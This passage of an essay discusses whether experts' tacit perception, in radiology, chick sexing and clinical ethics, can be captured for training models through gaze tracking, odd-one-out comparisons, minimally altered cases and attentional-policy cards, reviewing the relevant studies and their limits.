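Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) challenge this interpretation in *Finding cancer in mammograms*. They showed 12 experienced readers 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single mass. In dense breasts, where masses are hardest to see, readers who correctly reported a mass after viewing the image for a quarter of a second then clicked on it 10.8% of the time, compared with 4.4% for random clicks. Many of the misses were close, and with a wider margin the figures were 20.4% and 9.1%. Some correct reports would also have been lucky guesses by readers who had no idea where to click. After allowing for these, Carrigan and colleagues found no evidence in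 dense breasts that anyone had detected a mass without knowing roughly where it was.

However, all their abnormal images contained a distinct mass, while the original experiments included tissue distortions with no clear edge. Careless clicking also cannot explain how radiologists got information from a breast with no lesion. They may often have a rough idea of where a mass is and also respond to something in the texture of the whole breast. They do not seem to have judged simply by tissue density, since their ratings were unrelated to it, although Evans and colleagues say a larger study might find a link.

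A radiologist's considered verdict may leave out their first impression of a mammogram. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports that first impressions add to what people and machines find when they inspect the image in detail.

Labels alone may teach a little of this skill. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) trained 15 people with no medical background over nine sessions, giving them only the correct category after each image. The group as a whole did not improve significantly. The nine people who had made progress during training did improve on the final test, even on images without a lesion, but they lost the gain within 7 to 10 days.

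### Why a list of features may not be enough

Some philosophers hold that stated rules could never replace this kind of perception. Their arguments can be combined roughly as follows:

1. To judge a case well, an expert has to see what kind of case it is and which facts matter.
2. A list of features doesn't settle this, because people can see the same features in different ways.
3. A rule doesn't settle it either, because someone still has to see whether the rule fits the case.
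4. Therefore, features and rules cannot do all the work of her perception.

A drawing discussed in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) supports the second premise. It can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. The lines stay the same when a viewer switches from seeing the duck to seeing the rabbit, and someone who sees only the duck could copy the drawing perfectly. C and D likewise agree on every detail at the bedside.

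Polanyi tries to explain why experts cannot just list what they saw. In his account, we attend *from* the clues *to* what they mean together, as a pianist attends to the music and may stumble if they start watching their fingers. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he imagines a medical student listening to a radiologist discuss chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and some blotches between them. After a few weeks of looking and listening, the student forgets the ribs and begins to see the lungs.

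In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell defends the third premise. He argues that however carefully someone wrote down what kindness requires, following those rules mechanically would clearly be wrong in some cases. A kind person sees which fact about a situation calls for action, and McDowell considers this sensitivity a form of knowledge that rules can summarise only roughly.

In *The Idea of Perfection* (1964), Iris Murdoch describes a woman who behaves perfectly towards her son's wife but privately thinks her common and childish. Suspecting that she is being snobbish and jealous, the woman looks again and comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple and youthful. Her behaviour stays the same, yet Murdoch holds that something morally important has changed. Similarly, identical sets of verdict labels could come from different perceptions of the same cases.

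Critics can dispute both the second and the third premise. Most cases are less ambiguous than the duck-rabbit, and more information often settles how to see them. Learning how the daughter treats her mother at home, for example, might give the doctor reason to favour C or D. The rules people have written so far may also have exceptions only because they are too simple. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue along these lines in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They argue that because people learn a word like "kind" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases in ways that others recognise, the cases must have some pattern in common.

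That pattern may be too complicated for anyone to state, but a neural network can learn patterns that nobody has stated. The philosophers' argument is therefore a stronger objection to written rules and reasons than to examples. If an expert perceives more than she can say, thousands of her verdicts might convey more of what she perceives than her explanations do, unless the model learns a shortcut instead.

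The argument also allows that words can help a learner to see. Polanyi's student, for example, learned partly by listening. Wittgenstein accepts that people can learn, mainly through experience, to judge whether someone's feelings are genuine, and that a teacher can help by occasionally giving "the right tip".

### How professionals teach others to see

Charles Goodwin's *Professional Vision* (1994) describes how such teaching works. Professionals sort what they see with a *coding scheme*, *highlight* the relevant parts, and make *graphic representations* such as maps and diagrams. *Practices of Color Classification in Professional Discourse* (Goodwin, 1999) studies archaeologists who classify soil by comparing it with a standard colour chart. A student who learns to use the chart learns which colour differences matter, without needing a verbal definition of each shade.

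These techniques can also teach people to see something that is not there. One of Goodwin's cases is the first trial of the Los Angeles police officers whom a bystander filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. The defence went through the video almost frame by frame, and a police expert described King's small movements on the ground as signs of aggression. The jury did not convict any officer.

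Experts may learn to see what matters through shared practices, but they can then do it alone. The radiologists in the half-second experiments had no chart or colleague to help them. UC San Diego's reading guide to *Professional Vision* therefore goes too far when it summarises Goodwin as showing that this ability is a property of professional practices and not of the eye or brain.

### A minute's instruction in chick sexing

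Philosophers and psychologists often give chick sexing as an example of a skill that can't be put into words. Hatcheries need to separate male from female chicks soon after they hatch, and professionals can sort about 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, notes that in many cases these professionals claim to have no idea how they decide.

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They gave him 18 pictures of chicks' genital regions and asked him to circle the part that mattered. The researchers noticed that a pinhead-sized bump inside the circles was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

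The researchers then wrote a one-page guide with example drawings, which took about a minute to read. They told readers to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture, look between or just above their ends, and decide whether the swelling there was round like a ball (male), or pointed or flat (female).

| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the guide in between | 60.5% | 84% |
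| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Five professionals | 72% | – |

*Share of 18 pictures classified correctly, from Biederman and Shiffrar.*

The novices who read the guide also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This is better evidence than the scores are that the guide conveyed something about how professionals see the pictures.

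The experiment shows that a skill can seem impossible to put into words because nobody has yet found the right ones. Some of the professionals already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but those words are little use to a novice who doesn't know where to look. Carlson's circles showed where to look, and two outsiders worked out the rule from them. None of the professionals remembered seeing such diagrams during their training, in which they sorted live chicks and experts checked the results.

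But the novices did not become as good as professionals, whose best accuracy at work averaged 99.4%. The professionals did worse on the pictures, which came from a study of rare and difficult types. Even after an adjustment for how common each type is, the professionals scored only 84%, probably because they could not press on the bump to see how its shape changed. The researchers had also developed their rule from the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so it might work less well on new ones. The professionals said they had reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months but needed two to six years to reach their best, partly because they had to learn rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect experts recognise those types individually, without using the general rule.

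Chick sexing is also an unusually favourable case, because one visible contrast settles most of the judgements. Circling the glance in the hospital would not help a learner in the same way, since C and D would both circle it.

### What a record has to predict

A record captures an expert's perception if we can use it to predict aspects of her response to new cases that we couldn't predict from her verdicts and stated reasons alone. Each part of perception requires a different prediction.

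| Part of perception | What the record should predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | What she will notice and what she will miss | Whether she would catch the glance if the daughter sat behind her mother |
| Grouping | What she can reconstruct after a brief look, and which cases seem alike to her | Whether she would still suspect a problem if the remark came an hour after the glance |
| Seeing-as | What she expects next, and which new fact would change her mind | C will accept a second refusal in private, and D will not |
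| Salience | Which change to the case would change what she does | Whether she would still delay the operation if the woman had not glanced at her daughter |

The record should predict these responses better than a model trained on the expert's verdicts and written reasons does. It should also predict them better than the same kind of record from another expert, or it may capture only what everyone in the profession does. For example, an average map of where radiologists look matched their outlines almost as well as a map made for the particular film.

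A model that captures an expert's perception should predict her mistakes too. A model that is more accurate than the expert may be more useful, but it has not captured her perception if its output never shows uncertainty on the cases where she hesitates. Developers can also predict an expert's early impression instead of her final verdict, as researchers did for mammograms in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*.

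These tests can detect only differences in perception that affect some response. In Murdoch's example of the mother-in-law, researchers would miss the change of mind if they recorded only how she treated her daughter-in-law. But if they had asked her how her daughter-in-law meant a blunt remark, she would probably have said at first that it was meant to be rude, and after her change of mind that it was meant to be honest.

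## Recording perception with gaze, comparisons and altered cases

Eye movements seem to be the most direct record of an expert's perception, because a tracker can capture them while she works, without her having to put anything into words. Recording them also takes little of her time. In *Follow My Eye* (Wang, Ouyang et al., 2022), two radiologists read knee X-rays with a tracker under the screen and pressed a key to grade each knee, which is close to their normal work.

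An eye tracker records only where an expert's eyes pointed. It may miss how she groups features, what kind of case she thinks she is seeing and what stands out to her as a reason to act. Researchers try to capture these by having her compare cases, alter them or describe what she attends to.

### Ways to train on gaze

When people read an X-ray, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, which is a *fixation*, and then jump to another. The ordered list of fixations is a *scanpath*. Adding up the time spent on each spot gives a heat map, which loses the order. Developers use these recordings in three main ways:

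- **Masking.** They darken the parts of a film that the radiologist didn't look at and train the model on the rest.
- **Attention targets.** They compare the regions that influence the model with the radiologist's heat map and penalise any mismatch, much as others do with highlighted text. Wang and colleagues first threw out the quick searching movements and kept only the periods when the gaze settled. *Eyes on the Image* (2025) also adjusts the penalty for how dense and how scattered the fixations are.
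- **Scanpath prediction.** The model receives the spots that the radiologist has visited so far and predicts what is at the next one.

A model trained in any of these ways can read new films without an eye tracker. *FixationFormer* (2026) instead gives the model the radiologist's gaze as an input alongside the film. This raised a strong image model's accuracy by about 1 to 2.5% on one dataset and not at all on another. A version that received only the gaze did far better than chance on two datasets. A scanpath can therefore reveal the verdict, presumably because radiologists look longer at what they think is abnormal, so part of what a model learns from gaze may duplicate the label.

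### Eight readers and 80 films

In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained 910 models to find out how much masking helps and whether it matters whose gaze a developer uses. Five radiologists and three residents had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times over about three months. Each usable reading produced one masked film, for about 711 per reader and 5,685 in total.

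The models learned to grade lung disease from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) in two stages. The researchers first trained the whole network on masked films. They then froze it, attached a new classifier and trained only the classifier on the 80 original films. The baseline skipped the first stage, so its network had learned from everyday photographs and only its classifier had learned from X-rays. They repeated each condition with seven network designs and ten random starts, and tested the models on 2,897 films of other patients.

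They also tested the models, without further training, on two outside collections, where the only task was to separate normal films from abnormal ones. The measure was *AUC*, the chance that a model scores a random abnormal film higher than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50%, and the baselines scored 68.8% and 67.4%.

| Whose gaze | Masked films | Macro-F1, main test | AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
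|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | 711 | +1.9 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | +5.9 | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | +5.4 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Four radiologists, one resident | 3,541 | +5.3 | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| All eight | 5,685 | +7.5 | +4.2 | +0.8 |

*Change from the baseline in percentage points, from Kittisut and colleagues.*

On the main test, gaze from each of the four panels produced a statistically significant gain in F1, but gaze from any single reader did not. Gaze from all eight readers raised F1 only from 31.2 to 38.6, so the models were still poor at the task. Every panel helped on the first outside collection, but on the second no panel differed significantly from the baseline, and single readers' gaze made the models worse on average. The reader whose gaze had helped most on the main test ranked last of the eight on both outside collections.

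The effect of gaze depended heavily on the network design. With gaze from all eight readers, the five convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring areas, gained between 7.8 and 14.8 points. The other two networks were transformers, which can relate any part of an image to any other. Swin's score did not change, and ViT's fell from 24.5 to 17.1. Kittisut and colleagues suggest that 80 films are too few for transformers.

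It is unclear how much of the gain came from gaze. None of the 13 training conditions used random masks, although hiding random parts of an image is a common way to make a model more robust. The baseline is also weak, because the gaze-trained models updated their whole network on X-rays and the baseline did not. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of gaze from the effect of this extra training. The extra training may not explain the gain, though, since single-reader models also updated the whole network and gained little.

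Panels may also have outperformed single readers because they supplied more training data. A model trained with one reader saw about 9 masked versions of each film, while a model trained with eight saw 71. Kittisut and colleagues reply that the five radiologists supplied 68% more masked films than the three residents and yet helped slightly less. That is evidence against a simple effect of volume, but the benefit of more films could still level off after the first couple of thousand. A developer could settle this by training a model on 711 masked films drawn evenly from all eight readers and comparing it with a model trained on one reader's 711.

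In the same comparison, the residents' gaze worked as well as the radiologists', which counts against the idea that gaze carries expertise. With only one panel of each kind, though, this is weak evidence either way. The readers' gaze was also influenced by an AI system. In four of the nine readings they had its output beside the film, and in those they looked at about half as much of the image as in the others.

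### Real gaze against a random order

*A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did include a control for gaze. Its system, GazeWorld, starts from an existing medical image model called MedCLIP and divides each film into patches. It receives the patches in the order a radiologist first looked at them and predicts the model's internal description of the next one. It also predicts the patches that the radiologist never looked at. In the control conditions, the patches came in random order or row by row.

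| Model | CheXpert | RSNA | SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, before this training | 56.6 | 58.1 | 56.2 |
| Row-by-row order | 52.2 | 50.4 | 53.5 |
| Random order | 52.3 | 51.6 | 55.1 |
| Radiologists' order | 58.1 | 62.8 | 64.3 |

*AUC (%) on three sets of chest X-rays, with no training on their labels, from Li and colleagues.*

The radiologists' order clearly did better than the others. But both control orders left the model worse than it was before training, so comparing gaze with random order exaggerates what gaze added. The radiologists' order improved on the starting model by 1.5, 4.8 and 8.1 points. The table also lacks a condition that swaps scanpaths between films. Radiologists tend to look at the same places on any chest X-ray, so the model may have learned from a typical reading order rather than from what a radiologist noticed on a particular film.

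Gaze helped less than a tenfold increase in labels. With 1% of CheXpert's labels, about 2,200 films, training on gaze raised AUC from 74.7% to 78.4%. MedCLIP without gaze reached 82.9% with ten times as many labels. Those labels cost almost nothing because a program extracted them from existing reports. Recording gaze seems more worthwhile where labels are scarce and the radiologist is going to read the films anyway.

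In *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (2022), a mask based on radiologists' gaze did worse on one set of mammograms than a mask based on the model's own attention. The gaze mask kept a single compact region, and the researchers attribute the result to this mask cutting out some of what a radiologist looked at when their gaze was widely spread.

### Gaze paired with dictated findings

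In *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained Gaze-X, a model with 2 billion parameters, on the REFLACX recordings of radiologists' gaze and dictation. For each finding a radiologist named, the researchers grouped the fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds into regions. Gaze-X learned to match findings to regions, to reproduce the order in which the radiologist looked at them, and to put shuffled sequences back in order.

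The trained model wrote reports, answered questions about films and located findings, often better than larger models. Its predicted gaze positions correlated with the radiologists' at about 0.63 both horizontally and vertically. The correlations for its base model, Qwen2-VL, were 0.44 and 0.37 after the researchers trained it to locate findings with boxes drawn from the same gaze data.

None of this isolates the effect of gaze. Lee, Jing and colleagues removed the three training tasks one at a time, and performance fell each time, but removing a task also removes practice with films and findings. They did not train a version on random regions, on another film's gaze, or on the outlines that the REFLACX radiologists drew round each abnormality. A comparison with the outlines would show whether the model learns anything from gaze beyond the location of the abnormality.

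Gaze-X's attention maps were also about as similar to some radiologists' maps (0.89) as the radiologists' maps were to one another (above 0.9 on average). But all the maps showed most of the viewing time on the lungs and heart. Without knowing how similar the maps of two different films are, we cannot tell how much of the agreement is specific to the film being read.

### Looking without seeing

Better controls would not remove the main limit of gaze. In 1978, Harold Kundel and colleagues distinguished three ways in which a reader can miss a lung nodule:

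- In a *search error*, the reader's eyes never land on it.
- In a *recognition error*, the reader looks at it but does not recognise it.
- In a *decision error*, the reader recognises it as a possible nodule and wrongly dismisses it.

According to Mehta, Katamaneni and Awasthi (2026), in *RadAI*, search errors account for roughly a third of misses. In the other two thirds, then, the reader looked straight at the nodule. If radiologist B looks straight at a nodule but writes "normal", B's heat map may look the same as that of a colleague who found it.

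Readers can also see something without looking at it directly. A tracker follows only the narrow area of sharp central vision, so it may miss whatever gives radiologists their half-second impression of a mammogram. Masking would then delete that part of the image.

Gaze data would not distinguish ethicists C and D either, since both noticed the mother's glance at her daughter and disagreed only about whether it showed pressure or protectiveness.

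### What a fixation was for

Some researchers try to recover more from gaze by working out what the reader was looking for. Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, trained a model to label every fixation with the findings it served. Nobody had asked the radiologists, so the researchers inferred the correct labels from the timing of the dictated reports. They did this under three different assumptions:

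| Assumption about how radiologists search | Which findings a fixation serves | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| They work through a checklist | The one they are currently checking | 72.1 |
| They respond to whatever they notice | Any finding they have yet to finish reporting | 70.1 |
| They scan the whole film, then check | All of them in the first second, then one at a time | 71.1 |

*Results on one of two sets of recordings, from Pham and colleagues.*

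The model did about equally well under all three assumptions, which imply different purposes for the same fixation, so we can't use its performance to determine which is right. Pham and colleagues accept that intention cannot be observed directly in these recordings.

In *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) asked an easier question, whether gaze can show *where* a reported finding is. A typical reading in their data had 114 fixations and could cover several findings. They gave each fixation a weight for each finding and checked whether the peak of the resulting map fell inside the outline a radiologist had drawn.

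The peak of a map of all fixations fell inside the outline 41% of the time. Guessing the usual place for that kind of finding scored 50%. Combining the usual place with the fixations, the timing of the dictation and words such as "left" or "upper" raised the score to 79%, and a small trained model reached 83%.

The researchers also ran a test that the other gaze studies lack. They replaced each gaze recording with recordings from other patients' cases that had the same finding, described as being in the same part of the chest. Accuracy fell by 28 percentage points, which is good evidence that gaze contains information about the individual case, beyond a radiologist's usual route across an image. But that information concerns location, and the method works only once the radiologist has said what she found.

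### Replaying gaze for novices

Human learners can benefit from seeing where someone else looked. Mehta and colleagues describe an experiment in which novice radiographers watched a 20-second replay of another person's search before looking for nodules. Their detection score rose from 0.56 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect. The replay helped only if it showed a successful search.

The novices watched a replay of the same film they then judged, so the replay may have worked as a hint about that film. A 2013 study by Jarodzka and colleagues is better evidence of learning because it tested learners on new cases. Those who had watched a narrated replay with the expert's gaze marked on it interpreted the new cases more accurately than those who had watched it without the gaze. The gaze probably helped them connect the narration to the right part of the picture, as the circles on photographs of chicks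 did for novice chick sexers.

RadAI is meant to produce such replays without recording an expert. It predicts a scanpath from a film and its written report, then adds narration. In 60% of the narrated segments, most of the displayed gaze fell on the right part of the body, compared with 46% when the researchers matched findings to random stretches of the same scanpath. For fluid around the lungs, the figure was 29%. Mehta and colleagues have not yet tested the videos on learners.

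### The odd one out of three

An expert can also show what she perceives, without describing it, by comparing cases. In the *odd-one-out task*, she sees three cases and picks the one least like the others, which implies that she finds the other two most alike. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) uses 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 pictures of everyday objects, which is less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible sets of three.

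These choices can reshape how a model represents images. A vision model turns every image into a list of numbers, from which a program can calculate a similarity score $S$ for any two images. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) converts the three scores for images *a*, *b* and *c* into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ and } b \text{ are most alike}) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ab}} + e^{S_{ac}} + e^{S_{bc}}}$$

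If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the model gives a probability of 0.67 that a person will pick *c* as the odd one out. If the person picks *c*, the penalty is −ln 0.67, or about 0.4. Training stretches, rotates and shifts the model's representations to fit people's choices better. The method also accounts for how uncertain people are about a choice.

For the ethicists, a developer could put the woman's case beside two others:

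1. An elderly woman refuses an operation while her daughter answers for her.
2. A man refuses an operation after his son, who will inherit his house, has argued against it.
3. A widow refuses care because her children would insist on paying, though they know nothing about it.

Both ethicists might advise waiting and talking to the patient alone in all three cases. But C would probably pick the widow as the odd one out and D would pick the man, so this choice can distinguish two experts who give identical verdicts.

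It works only if both understand "alike" in the intended way. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites 1977 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who found that judgements of similarity depend on context and can change with the direction of the comparison. C might pick the man because he is the only man. The developer could instead ask which patient needs a different kind of conversation, but the more specific the question, the closer the answer is to another verdict.

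The number of comparisons is also a problem, since 100 cases make 161,700 possible sets of three. An expert could judge only a small sample, so the developer would have to choose sets that distinguish between plausible ways of seeing the cases. The 4.7 million choices concern everyday objects, which almost everyone perceives in much the same way. They show that the method can capture shared perception, but a specialist's perception is harder to test because few people can supply the choices.

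### The smallest change that flips a verdict

An expert can also make the smallest change to a case she has judged that reverses her verdict. This produces two nearly identical cases with opposite labels, and the difference between them shows what the verdict depended on.

In the equation fitted to radiologist A's scores, a ragged edge adds 2 points and each millimetre of diameter adds 0.3. If A refers patients who score 5 or more, A would refer a patient with a ragged 10 mm spot clear of the ribs, which scores 6. Smoothing the spot's edge lowers the score to 4 and flips the verdict, while shrinking the spot to 8 mm lowers the score only to 5.4 and leaves the verdict the same. A developer who knew only that smoothing the edge had flipped the verdict could work out that a ragged edge adds more than 1 point. Ordinary films rarely provide two examples that differ in only one feature.

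In the hospital case, C would have the woman repeat her refusal with her daughter out of the room, and would then respect it. D would leave the daughter where she is and have someone else offer to look after the mother. These alterations show directly how C and D differ, and each also provides a new training case.

The evidence on training is less encouraging. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers edit film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. Models trained only on the original reviews often failed on the edited ones, and training on both largely fixed this. But when Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained models on edited pairs of sentences, the models generalised no better than those trained on the same number of unedited ones, and did worse on some difficult tests.

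One possible reason is that people repeatedly make the same few edits, such as inserting "not", so the pairs are less varied than fresh examples would be. Experts could do the same. A developer could ask for two different alterations of each case, or rule out features that an expert has already used.

An altered case is also a prediction about the expert's own verdict, so it needs the same check as the "what if" answers in an interview. The developer can mix the altered case in with others some weeks later and see whether C's verdict changes. Images are harder to check, because a radiologist can't easily redraw a film and a clumsy edit could influence the second verdict.

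### Asking what deserves attention

The last method is to ask people what they pay attention to. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman describe a person's values as *attentional policies*, meaning what the person attends to when making a certain kind of choice well. Their chatbot presents a difficult situation, such as someone seeking advice about an abortion, and asks a participant how an AI should respond. It repeatedly steers the conversation from opinions to what the participant would pay attention to, then summarises the answers on a card.

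C's card might list "moments when someone else answers for the patient", and D's might list "signs that the patient is counting what her care will cost others". Such a card helps a novice more than the statement "it isn't clear that the refusal is her own", because it gives them something to look for with the next patient.

The researchers then show participants pairs of cards and ask whether a person who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. The answers form a network called a *moral graph*, in which the cards people consider wiser rank highest. They tried this with 500 Americans on three divisive questions. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% considered the final graph fair even if their own card had not ranked highest. On the abortion question, cards from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had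 labelled these women as experts.

These figures measure whether people endorse the result, not whether a card predicts what its owner will notice in a new case. People may list what they think they *ought* to attend to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), later work by some of the same researchers, extends the approach from AI models to institutions such as markets and democracies. It sets out a research programme but does not test whether the cards predict what people notice.

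### How the four methods score

The scores below cover the four parts of perception. Experiments with experts, mainly those using swapped recordings, support the score for gaze on attention. The other scores are judgements based on how the methods work.

| Record | Attention | Grouping | Seeing-as | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Good for where she looked, not for what she took in | Weak: returning between two spots may mean that she is comparing them | None | Weak: a long look can mean doubt or importance |
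| Odd one out | None | Good for which cases she groups, poor for features within a case | Good, if the three cases are well chosen | Weak |
| Altered cases | Weak: covers only what she thinks of changing | Fair: two features may flip the verdict only together | Good | Good, once she has judged the altered case |
| Attentional policies | Fair: covers what she means to look for | Weak | Fair | Fair: covers what she believes matters |

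Gaze data is best at capturing the part of perception where C and D agreed, but captures nothing of the part where they differed. It suits problems where the difficulty is finding the right place to look, which is why it has been most useful in radiology. For a judgement like C and D's, altered cases seem a better use of an expert's time, even though each one might take several minutes.

None of these studies tested whether a record predicts an expert's responses better than her verdicts and reasons do, or better than a colleague's record does. A small version of that test would be easy to run, with C and D each altering 20 cases, writing their reasons, and then judging 50 new cases. If C's alterations predict her new verdicts no better than D's alterations do, her alterations capture what ethicists have in common rather than how C in particular sees a case.
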